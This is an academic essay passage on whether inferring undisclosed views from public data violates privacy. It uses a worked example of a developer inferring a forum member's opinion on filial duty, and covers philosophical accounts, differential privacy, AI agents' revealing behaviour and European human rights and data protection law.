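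### A chain of innocent steps

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues instead that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He calls this the Inference Principle.

In Mainz's main example, Jones often bores his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public databases and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. His computer then calculates that Jones is very likely to vote Republican, which Jones always does. Jones had no idea that his truck could reveal his vote, and he didn't want Tim to know how he votes. Mainz thinks that Tim nevertheless respected Jones's rights, because Jones told him about the truck, the databases were open to anyone, and the computer only combined the two.

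Mainz compares this reasoning to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. If every step toward a conclusion about Jones was legitimate, it is hard to see how reaching it could have violated Jones's privacy. But drawing the inference is itself one of the steps, and Rumbold and Wilson think the wrong occurs there, so Mainz needs an independent reason to consider that step innocent.

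Mainz gives two arguments against a right against inference. First, such a right would make certain thoughts into rights violations. He believes that even racist thoughts violate nobody's rights, although discriminating against someone because of them may. He adds that Tim did not even do the reasoning in his head. Second, people constantly draw such conclusions about each other. If a woman hides her politics but all her friends are outspoken about theirs, everyone who knows them will guess hers, and few would say that they had violated her rights. Mainz applies the same reasoning to Facebook when it infers a person's politics from her friends' posts.

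Mainz also denies that a person has to intend to waive her right to privacy in order to waive it. On some accounts, to consent is to communicate consent, so a person whose behavior communicates it has consented, whatever she intended. He notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and he thinks they should sometimes have been more careful.

The principle seems to imply that the developer did not violate Nora's right to privacy, but only if it obtained her posts legitimately. Mainz does not commit himself to an account of what that requires, and he concedes that companies may have gathered much of their data wrongly. He also considers a questioner who asks for harmless facts because he knows they will reveal something the other person would want to hide. Mainz suggests that the questioner may have obtained the facts by deception, so the principle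 would not protect him. A care adviser that chatted with residents about their parents in order to find out the residents' moral views could be accused of the same deception. Mainz also allows that it may be wrong to use an innocent inference, for example to manipulate voters.

### X-raying a safe

Thomson and her critics agree that someone who X-rays a private safe to see what is inside violates the owner's privacy. In *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, Munch (2021) defends what Munch calls the symmetry thesis, that there is no principled reason to treat statistical inference differently. If X-raying Nora's diary would wrong her, then using a model to infer what she wrote there could wrong her too.

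An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that seeing is usually better evidence than statistics. A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs; this is an F; so this is probably a G." For example, most people who write such posts deny the duty, and Nora writes such posts, so she probably denies it. Strictly, this supports only a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) that she denies the duty, while a clear look at her diary could justify simply believing that she does.

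Munch thinks earlier writers, including Rumbold and Wilson, overlooked this difference. He argues that, on the most influential accounts of why privacy violations are wrong, the reasons still apply when the evidence shows only that something is very likely. One such reason is that someone may later abuse the information, and a person who wants to shun those who reject filial duty could shun Nora without being certain that she rejects it. Munch therefore proposes that people have an interest in "credal privacy," or privacy regarding how confident others are about their affairs. He doesn't say which particular inferences violate privacy, because that depends on which account of privacy is correct.

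Munch speaks of "sufficiently high" credences but gives no threshold, and a developer's confidence in the town example can vary widely. If he knows only that Nora has not professed the dissenting view, he should be 33 percent confident that she holds it. A flag from the 80 percent accurate test described earlier should raise his confidence to 67 percent, and a flag from the stricter test should raise it to 83 percent. An X-ray might bring it close to 100 percent. Confidence of 67 percent seems far lower than he would have from seeing the page.

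The 120 people whom the original test flags by mistake may not have lost any privacy. Mainz finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could violate her privacy, and he sets the issue aside by assuming that the inferences are correct. Munch raises a similar puzzle about a gay man when the evidence leads others to think he almost certainly isn't gay. Munch sees some merit both in saying that this violates the man's privacy and in saying that it doesn't. On Marmor's account, the 120 might have a complaint, since a false conclusion also interferes with how they present themselves. But they would more naturally complain that the developer is wrong about them than that he has exposed them.

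Mainz replies only briefly to the symmetry thesis. He thinks his principle explains why people object to the X-ray and not to the inference, since Tim starts with information he is entitled to have. The disagreement is about what makes the X-ray wrong. Marmor and Thomson share the intuition that it uses something that belongs to the owner without permission, and nothing like this happens to Nora, because she published her posts. But if the X-ray is wrong because the owner loses control over who learns what, the model also takes that control from Nora.

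Both explanations may be partly right. Most owners would object to an X-ray of their safe even if the safe turned out to be empty, which suggests the intrusion is wrong in its own right. That counts against a strict symmetry, but it does not show the inference is harmless.

### Beliefs that nobody chooses

People cannot always help drawing conclusions, which poses a problem for any duty not to infer. Rumbold and Wilson imagine a friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a chef. You taste his coq au vin and know at once that he didn't. They say you had no duty to avoid this conclusion, because you couldn't have avoided it, but you may still have a duty not to repeat it.

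Mainz argues that this excuse doesn't go far enough. Suppose Tim already knows how trucks and votes are related, and knows that he won't be able to help making the inference if he learns what Jones drives. He can still avoid learning what Jones drives. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, he seems to have at least some duty to look away when Jones pulls into the driveway, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about his truck, even though Jones wants to tell him. If Tim could not reason well enough to make the inference, he might even have a duty not to take a logic course.

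This is a good objection to a demanding duty between neighbors, but it has less force against a duty on developers. A developer can respect Nora's privacy without blocking his ears. He only has to refrain from running the analysis, as Tim could have done in the original case. General-purpose chatbots complicate this somewhat, since the study of American students suggested that such chatbots may adapt to a user's politics without being told to. But a company still decides whether to store what it infers about users and whether to test for this adaptation.

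Some philosophers argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about. Mark Schroeder and Rima Basu defended this idea, called doxastic wronging, in 2018. According to Mainz, it means that certain thoughts can be wrongful in themselves, regardless of their causes or consequences, and Schroeder and Basu touch on the possibility that some beliefs violate privacy. Thomson, by contrast, held that someone can violate a man's privacy by watching him or listening in on him, but not by "simply knowing something about him."

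Munch points out that many have followed her remark but few have defended it. He argues that the commitments behind the right to privacy sometimes give people a duty to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. A forum member who had read Nora's posts would then have a reason not to make up his mind about her view. Such a duty is possible only if people have some direct control over what they believe, which Munch admits is controversial. He also invites readers who find his conclusion excessive to revise the account of privacy that led to it.

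In Nora's case, the belief itself seems the least likely thing to have wronged her. The usual examples of beliefs that wrong people are racist ones, which insult their targets. The belief about Nora is true, and she could defend the view it attributes to her. If the belief wronged her regardless of how it was formed, a neighbor who learned of her view by accident from her husband would wrong her just as much. She has a better complaint against someone who set out to discover what she had declined to tell him.

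### Taking posts out of their setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity concerns where information goes. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), she observes that every setting has norms about what information is appropriate in it. People tell doctors about their bodies and loan officers about their finances, but they may resent a store clerk who asks for their name when they pay in cash. Breaking these norms violates contextual integrity, even if the information isn't intimate or secret. Nissenbaum also denies that whatever people disclose in public is "up for grabs."

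She borrows an example from Ferdinand Schoeman about a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and coworkers in Sacramento. Being open in one city doesn't waive her right to be left alone about it in the other. Similarly, Nora wrote her posts for people who look after a parent, and a developer who copies them to study the town's morals uses them for a purpose that neither she nor her readers had in mind.

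Combining Nora's forty posts makes the privacy problem worse, because any one of them would reveal very little about her view. Nissenbaum quotes the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who in 1985 imagined neighbors writing down everything they saw from their windows and pooling their notes. None of them would have seen anything secret, but the pooled notes would form a detailed profile of everyone who passed. Nissenbaum argues that such a collection can expose a person profoundly, partly because others can infer new facts from it.

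Contextual integrity could also help Mainz's Inference Principle, which needs an account of when someone holds information legitimately. If moving Nora's posts out of the forum violates its norms, the developer did not obtain them legitimately and the principle does not excuse him. Mainz and Nissenbaum could then both object to what the developer did, although for Mainz the violation would be the copying. They would disagree with Rumbold and Wilson about a forum member who read all forty posts on the forum and worked out Nora's opinion.

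The theory gives weaker support to objections from residents who write to the adviser directly. They expect it to use their messages to advise them, and a good human adviser would form some idea of a client's values. The norms may therefore permit the inference as long as it stays within the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT users minded inferences less when the provider used them than when advertisers did.

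Norms also change, and Nissenbaum takes seriously the objection that people will get used to surveillance. She replies that some norms are more than conventions because they protect something valuable, such as the freedom to decide how close to be to different people. That gives Nora a reason to object even if every forum in the country becomes training data, provided her control over who knows her view is valuable in this way.

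### What deliberate silence adds

Nora refused to state her opinion. Suppose another member, Paul, holds the same view and has written much the same posts, but nobody has asked him about it and he wouldn't mind if people knew. If deliberate silence strengthens a claim to privacy, Nora should have a better claim than Paul.

Rumbold and Wilson's account clearly supports Nora, because the duty depends on what others have reason to think a person wants to keep private, and she has said publicly that she wants this kept private. Marmor's account also supports her, because he thinks the right protects control over self-presentation, which she exercised by declining to answer. Under contextual integrity her refusal matters less, because the norms depend on the setting, and copying the posts violates them for Paul as much as for her.

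Nora's refusal makes no difference under Mainz's principle, since Jones did not want Tim to know his vote either. But Mainz can no longer reply that people can consent without intending to if their behavior communicates consent, because Nora's behavior communicated the opposite. He would have to say that she gave up her privacy over her opinion by publishing the posts, even while publicly refusing to share it. That is harder to accept than the claim that Jones, who said nothing on the subject, gave up his.

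But a wish for secrecy can't create a right by itself. Marmor defends a right only to reasonable control, and someone who wants to hide how he treats people in his care may have no claim to that secrecy. Nora's case is stronger because she wants to withhold an opinion, and her father already has a place in a home. Rumbold and Wilson would add that an infringement can be justified, so even a strong claim might give way to an urgent need.

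Refusing to answer can also reveal a person's view. In a town where it is safe to endorse the duty and risky to reject it, a refusal is some evidence that the person rejects it. Suppose someone put the question to all 900 residents who do not profess the dissenting view, and that half of the 300 who hold it declined to answer, along with one in ten of the 600 who don't. Of the 210 people who refused, 150, or 71 percent, would hold the view. A developer who knew only that Nora had declined to answer could be more confident that she holds it than if the original test had flagged her.

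Mainz's principle lets the developer treat Nora's refusal as further legitimately obtained evidence. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, he would be using her request for privacy to infer what she wanted to keep private. They do not require him to forget that she refused, and a neighbor who heard her might be unable to avoid drawing the obvious conclusion. The developer has more choice. He can know that people in this town guard their opinions on filial duty without knowing what any of them thinks, so he can exclude the subject before the analysis begins, without examining Nora's posts to find out whether she is hiding something.

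## Inferences that no person reads and inferences about groups

A developer who does analyze posts about filial duty can still say that he kept Nora's secret, because a model processed her posts and adjusted its advice without any employee seeing what it inferred about her views. Or he can say that he was never interested in Nora herself and only wanted to estimate how many residents share her view. Intelligence agencies have defended mass surveillance with a version of the first reply, and census offices rely on something like the second when they publish their tables.

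### Whether a machine can take away someone's privacy

On the epistemic account of privacy, a person has privacy about a fact with respect to someone else as long as the other person neither knows nor rationally believes it. Munch explains in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* that this account fits ordinary cases well. Someone who reads your diary takes away some of your privacy because she learns things about you. On this account, Nora lost privacy with respect to her husband when she told him her view, but she has lost none with respect to a developer who never looks at his model's inference about it.

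Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, applied similar reasoning to the NSA and GCHQ, the American and British agencies that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 were collecting internet and phone data in bulk. Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If she hasn't opened it, he has temporarily lost control of the diary but has lost no privacy. He concludes that the agencies did not violate people's privacy by collecting messages that nobody read.

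He does not conclude that the collection was harmless. In another version of the story, the stranger never opens the diary but pretends that she has and demands £100,000. The owner still has his privacy but has lost his security, which may well be the worse loss. Whoever holds the diary can also profit from it, leaving its owner worse off. People who can't tell whether anyone has read their secrets tend to act as if someone has. Residents who suspect that the care adviser profiles them might stop asking about nursing homes, even if nobody opens a profile.

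Macnish's argument helps the developer less than it might seem to, because he assumes that a human does the reading and admits at the end that he has not explored automated analysis. He writes that if a search by software counts as access, the agencies grossly violated privacy after all, since their software presumably searched everything they collected.

Many lawyers think an inference that no person reads does not invade privacy. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that computer searches do not invade privacy because "search programs are not sentient beings." Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, disagrees. He draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. A cat, for example, can know that it sees a bird without being able to explain how it knows. Kerr argues that machines can form beliefs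 in this sense, and his examples include the software that the retailer Target used to pick out customers who were probably pregnant.

One objection is that reliability isn't enough for knowledge, since a thermometer is reliable but doesn't know anything. Some philosophers therefore require a knower to grasp what would support a belief. Kerr thinks some machines come close enough to meeting this requirement, such as Xavier, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It kept revising its estimate of its location as new sensor readings came in, and moved accordingly. Kerr argues only that machines can diminish privacy, and leaves open when doing so wrongs anyone.

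What the adviser does matters more to Nora than whether it has beliefs. If it treats her as someone who rejects the duty, she is in much the same position as a client whose human adviser has guessed her view and tactfully says nothing. The adviser will not think less of her or avoid her, so she is spared some of what people fear from exposure, but only as long as its conclusion doesn't reach anyone who might.

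### Whether training a model is an inquiry into anyone

Even people who like the epistemic account tend to think that collecting data can violate the right to privacy when no one reads it. In one of Munch's examples, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house but never watches the footage. In another, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. On the epistemic account, neither Dough nor Linda has lost any privacy, yet Barrack and Shoshana both seem to have violated their right to it.

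Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, shows how the right to privacy could cover more than actual access. On his modified definition, someone violates a person's right either by accessing their private matters or by putting those matters at risk of access. A hacker who removes the protection from your cloud files plausibly violates your right even if nobody opens them. Since almost anything can raise such a risk slightly, Lundgren suggests that the definition might require a substantial increase in risk. He argues only that the definition would explain people's intuitions about control, not that they should adopt it.

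By this standard, a file that lists Nora as 67 percent likely to reject the duty could violate her right as soon as it exists, depending on how well the developer guards it. Munch objects that risk can't be the whole explanation. Shoshana may reason so poorly that Linda faces almost no risk, but Shoshana still shouldn't have read the diary.

In a 2024 book, Carissa Véliz argues that the right to privacy protects "robust privacy," which a person has only if she would also keep her privacy in a range of other circumstances. Someone violates the right by securing a position from which he can invade her privacy, intending to do so now, later or if some circumstance arises. This account covers Barrack, who only has to press play. Munch thinks it also wrongly covers Sophia, who buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda and then drops the plan. He thinks Sophia would violate Miranda's right only by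 using the device.

Munch proposes instead that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry. A person inquires when she wants the answer to a question and takes steps toward finding it. Barrack and Shoshana both gathered evidence, while Sophia only acquired the means to gather it. The proposal gives only a necessary condition, because many inquiries violate nobody's rights.

Marmor describes a case that poses a problem for Munch. Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine, aims it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house, and violates her privacy by accident. Because Bob had no question in mind, Munch widens the condition to include steps that could form part of an inquiry, whatever the person intended, much as criminal law covers negligent as well as intentional killing.

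Whether a developer inquires into Nora by training a model depends on what he is trying to find out. Suppose he trains a classifier to flag residents who reject the duty and runs it on her posts. He has asked a question about her and gathered evidence, so he has inquired into her view even if he never opens the results. If he only wants to know how common the view is, his question is about the town, and he isn't inquiring into Nora under Munch's original condition. Under the wider condition, he may still be inquiring into her if his method gives each resident a score, because someone curious about Nora would take exactly that step.

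A company that trains a general-purpose language model on the whole forum isn't trying to answer a question about Nora either. Like Sophia, it acquires something that could later be used to answer questions about people, but Sophia's device contains nothing about Miranda, while the model has learned from what Nora wrote. Munch's wider condition would include copying Nora's posts, because the copying could form part of an inquiry into her. It would also include a library's archiving of the forum, so it leaves much for the rest of an account of privacy to settle.

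The case is clearer once someone asks the trained model what Nora thinks, and it is also fairly clear when the adviser infers her view to tailor its answers. The software may not be inquiring into anything, but a developer who lets it profile people is at least as careless as Bob. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that no particular employee wanted to know, since Munch accepts that groups can inquire.

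### What an agent's behavior gives away

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, rejects the defense without deciding whether machines can know things. If a machine understands the data, it breaches privacy by analyzing them. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. This was a good argument against the counterterrorism software Müller had in mind, which produced long lists of suspects that investigators had to check. The care adviser changes its advice without anyone checking its inferences first, but people who watch what it does may complete the analysis themselves.

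Suppose a silent resident has a personal AI agent that writes messages and makes arrangements for her. The agent has inferred what she thinks about filial duty but never mentions the inference. When a hospital asks where her mother should go after an operation, the agent requests a place in a nursing home before it asks about care at home. Suppose also that agents do this with probability 0.9 for residents who reject the duty and 0.2 for the others, some of whom have parents who need a nurse at night.

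Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, describe such leaks with three imaginary people. Alice holds some data and releases something that depends on them, Bob wants to learn something useful from the release, and Eve wants to learn about the data themselves. Eve knows how the release depends on the data, so she can reason backward with Bayes' rule. Here the agent's action is the release, and the hospital's social worker could play the part of Eve. She starts from the one-in-three chance that a silent resident rejects the duty:

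P(rejects the duty | action) = (0.9 × 1/3) ÷ (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) ≈ 0.69

If all 900 silent residents of a town had such agents, this action would occur for 270 of the 300 who reject the duty and 120 of the 600 who accept it. A resident whose agent took the action would therefore have a 69 percent chance (270 out of 390) of rejecting the duty. If a second, equally informative action were independent of the first, both would occur for 243 residents who reject the duty and 24 who accept it, which raises the chance to 91 percent. An agent's failure to act when it has the opportunity is also evidence of the resident's attitude.

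| What the social worker sees | Chance that the resident rejects the duty |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% |
| One opportunity, action taken | 69% |
| One opportunity, action not taken | 6% |
| Two opportunities, action taken once | 22% |
| Two opportunities, action taken twice | 91% |

This works only if the two actions are independent, meaning that among people with the same view, one action doesn't make the other more likely. They may well not be. If the agent acts only on a single stored guess about the resident, both actions follow from that guess, and the social worker learns little from the second that she didn't learn from the first. She also has to know roughly how agents behave. A brother would have only a vague idea, but a hospital or an insurer that deals with hundreds of agents could learn what each action usually means.

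A developer could make the agent's actions less revealing by having it treat residents more alike. If it took the action with probability 0.6 for residents who reject the duty and 0.5 for the rest, seeing the action once would raise the chance that a resident rejects the duty only to about 38 percent. But the agent would then hardly be acting on the resident's view, which was the purpose of inferring that view.

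Computer scientists study a more general version of the social worker's problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and a reward function scores each outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that gets a high total score under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy or examples of behavior.

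The answer is never unique. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for the problem in 2000, noted that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because no choice is then better than another. Less trivially, an agent that always asks for nursing homes might give weight to its user's freedom from a duty, her mother's medical needs, or the cost of a live-in carer. More varied situations help separate these explanations. If the hospital offers free nursing at home and the agent still declines, cost and medical need become less likely explanations. An observer with a copy of the agent could test it on hundreds of invented cases without the resident finding out.

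The observer can infer only what the agent is pursuing, which may not be what its user believes. If the agent misjudged the resident, the social worker will arrive at the same mistaken view of her. On the epistemic account, the resident has then kept her privacy about her real view, although the hospital now has a false idea of her.

When the agent is right, the defense that only a machine has the information fails as soon as the agent acts where people can see. A confidence of 69 percent is not knowledge, but according to Kerr, the philosopher Martijn Blaauw holds that weaker states than knowledge can also diminish privacy. Blaauw also holds that privacy comes in degrees. The resident loses more of it as more people learn more about her.

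### Why totals can still point to a person

The developer's other defense is that he uses only aggregate inferences, such as the estimate that 400 of the town's 1,000 adults reject the duty. But a total can expose someone if it changes noticeably with a single person's answer. If the count was 399 before Nora joined the survey and 400 afterward, anyone who sees both figures knows she said she rejects the duty.

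Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such effects. Let *x* and *x′* be any two datasets that differ in one entry, and let *q* be a procedure that produces an output with some randomness. As Bell and colleagues state the original definition, the procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *A* of possible outputs,

*q*(*A* | *x*) ÷ *q*(*A* | *x′*) ≤ *e*^ε

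The guarantee is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. If ε is 0.1, then *e*^ε is about 1.105, so changing Nora's entry can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. A standard method for a simple count is to add random noise that averages 1/ε in size, so the developer might publish 391 or 408 instead of 400. He could also have residents add noise to their own answers, as in randomized response.

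Suppose an observer knows everyone's answer except Nora's and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she rejects the duty. With ε at 0.1, the published figure can raise that estimate to at most 36 percent or lower it to no less than 31 percent. The limit loosens as the developer publishes more figures from the same data. Ten such releases add up to an ε of 1, which could raise the estimate to as much as 58 percent.

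The guarantee limits how much Nora's entry can change the results, but not what people can conclude about her from facts about the town. Suppose 150 of the 900 silent residents have a parent in a nursing home, and 120 of those 150 reject the duty. Anyone who learns these figures and knows from Nora's posts that her father lives in a home can infer an 80 percent chance that she rejects the duty. Had she refused to take part, the figures would have been 119 out of 149, which is still about 80 percent. Noise of about ten people wouldn't hide the pattern either. Bell and colleagues note that differential privacy cannot stop people from using what they learn about populations against individuals.

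The US Census Bureau, for example, found that an attacker who knew people's age, sex and address could work out their race and ethnicity from the 2010 census tables with 75 percent precision for 85 percent of respondents. It considered this unacceptable and adopted a new method, based on differential privacy, that adds noise to the counts. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* then tested a simpler approach on a version of the 2010 data protected by the new method, assigning each person the most common race and ethnicity in their census block, a small area with up to several thousand residents. This approach needed only a person's address and achieved the same 75 percent precision for 98 percent of respondents. It was right almost every time for 11 percent of respondents, because many blocks contain only one group.

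The noise seriously distorted only the figures for blocks of nine people or fewer. However, the paper doesn't conclude that the new method failed. The Bureau had said it meant to permit inferences of this sort. In its example, someone guesses that a man in Montana is white because 89.4 percent of people there reported being white. The guess doesn't depend on any one person's confidential answer, including his.

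The same reasoning gives the developer a good defense if he uses the totals only to decide how the adviser speaks to everyone. He can take the figure of 40 percent and decide that the adviser should not present the duty as common ground. Nobody then draws a conclusion about Nora in particular. But if the adviser asks users whether they have a parent in a home and treats those who say yes as 80 percent likely to reject the duty, it turns an aggregate inference into an individual one, and the noise in the survey does not prevent this.

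### What other people's data reveal

Differential privacy also protects people less than they might expect when their data are related. If Nora's family all think alike, removing her answer from the survey still leaves her husband's and her sister's. Scholars call such connections privacy dependencies.

Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* begins with a case about identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease, and posts the news online. Carl took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result would also reveal Peter's predisposition. Carl accuses Peter of violating his privacy, and Peter replies that he may share whatever he likes about himself.

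Statistical dependencies involve many more people. Drivers who tell a company what they drive and how they vote help it make guesses like Tim's about Jones and his truck, which makes it harder for other drivers to hide their politics. In the town, the 100 residents who openly reject the duty might let the developer train on their chats with the adviser. A model that learns how such people ask about fees, guilt and brothers who don't help can then recognize the same signs in Nora's messages, even if she keeps her own messages out of the training data.

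Munch and Mainz don't think the volunteers wrong her. They argue that a duty is fair only if the people who have it can in principle find out what it requires, and nobody can know everything that others might infer from a remark. In one of their cases, Miles tells a friend about his brother's odd behavior and carefully avoids mentioning health. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong with the brother, but it would be unfair to blame Miles for this.

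Their second argument concerns what people give up when they share something. If everyone had to avoid disclosures that might reveal something about Nora, it would seem unfair to them if she didn't have to accept whatever others could infer from her own posts. But having to accept those inferences would also be unfair to her, since she can't foresee them any better than Miles could. Munch and Mainz therefore conclude that people don't wrong others by talking about themselves, and don't waive any rights they may have against inference by doing so. Mainz himself doubts that such rights exist, but even on this view the developer can't say that Nora gave up her claim by posting.

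They allow exceptions where the consequences are easy to foresee. Peter's case may be one, because everyone knows that identical twins share their genes. The case of a husband who announces that he and his wife have always agreed about what children owe their parents is similar. So is that of an organization that releases a badly anonymized database, because professionals know the risks and can guard against them.

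The developer seems closer to the database owner than to Miles. Müller (2025), however, concludes that people who work with big data analytics and AI often can't make the judgments needed to protect privacy. That would be a poor excuse for this developer, because he set out to find views that residents had not professed and so knew what kind of secret his model might uncover.

### Whether a group has a claim of its own

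If no resident is singled out, perhaps the silent residents are wronged as a group. Westin's 1967 definition described privacy as a claim of "individuals, groups, or institutions." Munch and Mainz mention, but do not assess, a more recent view from Luciano Floridi and others that groups can have privacy, and even privacy rights, over and above those of their members.

The idea is most plausible for groups that can make decisions. Suppose a congregation in the town votes behind closed doors to stop teaching that children must take in their parents, and agrees to keep this quiet for a year. A journalist runs the congregation's newsletters through a model and infers the result. She has not learned how any member voted, but she has overridden the congregation's joint decision about what to disclose and when.

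The 300 silent residents have never decided anything together, and most of them probably don't know who the others are, so nobody could waive a right on their behalf. If the group instead includes everyone who rejects the duty, 100 of its members do so openly and may be glad to see the total published. The 600 who accept the duty also have an interest in knowing what their town thinks. A group right to keep the total secret would let some residents withhold a fact about the whole town.

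Individual residents may still have a complaint. Suppose people in the town used to assume that almost everyone who kept quiet accepted the duty. Once they read that a third of the silent residents reject it, they have some reason to wonder about each one, including the 600 who don't reject it. Nora's silence now protects her less, even though nobody has looked at her posts. Each resident can make this complaint for herself, so it doesn't depend on a group right. It also seems fairly weak, since any accurate report about a population changes what people may reasonably suspect about its members.

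The objection becomes stronger as the groups get smaller. Nora's neighbors can learn much less about her from a figure for the whole town than from a figure for families with a parent in a particular home. The developer can refuse to publish such breakdowns, or even the total. But he can't keep the total entirely secret if the adviser uses it, because telling every user that many people in town reject the duty reveals roughly what the total is.

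## Legal protection for convictions a person has not disclosed

Two bodies of European law protect people who keep their convictions to themselves. Human rights law limits what a state may do to find out what someone believes, and data protection law limits what anyone, including a company, may do with information about a person. Both developed largely around matters such as religion and politics, so they protect Nora's faith or her vote better than her opinion about what children owe their parents.

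### The right not to say what one believes

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may sometimes restrict how people act on a belief, for example to protect public safety, but it may not interfere with the belief itself. Lawyers call this inner sphere the *forum internum*. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a similar guarantee, and in 1993 the committee that monitors the covenant wrote that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or religion.

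In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights applied the idea to a Greek lawyer, Theodoros Alexandridis, who wanted to join the bar without swearing a religious oath. He could make a solemn declaration instead, but according to Religion Clause's *European Court Finds Greece Violated Religious Rights of Bar Applicant* (2008), he first had to sign a document indicating that he was not an Orthodox Christian. The Court held that this requirement violated Article 9 and awarded him 2,000 euros.

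The Court went further in *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010). Turkish identity cards had a box for religion, and Işık's said "Islam" although he considered himself an Alevi. Some Alevi scholars regard Alevism as a separate religion. The Court held by six votes to one that the box violated his freedom of religion. It said that people have a right not to disclose their beliefs, and that a state may not make them act "in such a way that it is possible to conclude" whether they hold them. It added, citing the Alexandridis case, that authorities may not "seek to discover" a person's religious beliefs.

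By then Turkey had started to let people leave the box blank. The Court thought this didn't help, because people with a blank box would stand out from everyone else. Nora's refusal to answer singles her out in the same way. The Court suggested removing the box from all cards.

The dissenting judge, Ireneu Cabral Barreto, thought the court's majority had gone too far. Someone who asks for a blank box might be Alevi, Christian, Jewish or atheist, so the request does not tell the authorities what that person believes. That is true, but the request is still evidence that the person does not belong to the majority faith.

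Greece lost two later cases of this kind. In the first, parents who wanted to exempt their children from religious education had to declare that the children were not Orthodox Christians. According to ECHRCaseLaw's summary of the 2019 judgment, this requirement put an undue burden on the parents to disclose information from which others could infer their beliefs. In the second, *Stavropoulos and Others v. Greece* (2020), officials had written "naming" beside a girl's first name in her birth record, which implied that her parents had not had her christened. The Court held that this interfered with the family's right not to reveal their beliefs, even though the record did not directly mention religion.

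These judgments therefore cover inference, but in each case the state had made someone sign a declaration or had recorded information that revealed their beliefs in an official document. Nora wrote her posts voluntarily. The phrase "seek to discover" could apply more widely, because an official can try to discover a belief without forcing anyone to act. Read that way, Article 9 would forbid a public health service to run a classifier on residents' posts to learn their religion, even if they had written the posts freely. But the Court used the phrase in disputes about oaths and identity cards, and may not have had such a case in mind.

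In his 2021 report on freedom of thought, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them and not having others manipulate them. He also proposed that states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely, and he discussed technologies that infer thoughts as a possible threat to this freedom. His report is useful for Nora because freedom of thought covers opinions on any subject, while the Strasbourg cases concern religion. However, a Special Rapporteur can only make recommendations, and courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought requires on its own.

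### Inferred beliefs as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, binds companies as well as public bodies. Its Article 9 prohibits processing several kinds of sensitive data, including personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. There are ten exceptions, including cases where the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

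In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing the names of officials' spouses and partners counts as processing sensitive data, because readers could often infer an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name. Lithuania had required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including those names. The Court's reasoning applies equally to names, purchases or posts that indirectly reveal a belief.

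Later judgments dealt with inferences that are wrong or uncertain. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might have bought them for someone else. Suppose the developer's test had looked for a religious belief instead of a view about parents. The 120 residents it flagged by mistake would have had the same protection as the 240 it flagged correctly, although philosophers doubt that a false belief about someone can violate her privacy. A 67 percent probability might also have been enough for protection, since the Court set no threshold.

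Case C-446/21, also from 2024, concerned what a company may do after people have disclosed something about themselves in public. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. He had not put this on his Facebook profile, but he received advertisements aimed at gay people. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public at the panel, but held that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from outside websites and apps and analyze them to target advertisements at him.

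The ruling also protects people who have avowed a view. If one of the town's outspoken residents announces her religion at a meeting, a company may be able to use the announcement, but it can't treat her statement as permission to search her browsing history for more evidence of her faith. Nora is in a stronger position because she publicly declined to give her opinion. In the 2023 case, the Court asked whether a person had explicitly intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public. That test is closer to the view of philosophers who think no one can waive privacy by accident than to Thomson's view.

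### The attempt to exclude inferences

In November 2025 the press obtained a draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The draft would have limited special protection to data that "directly reveals" a belief or other sensitive trait. As quoted by PYMNTS, it excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction." The Court had used similar words in the Lithuanian case to describe what the law does cover.

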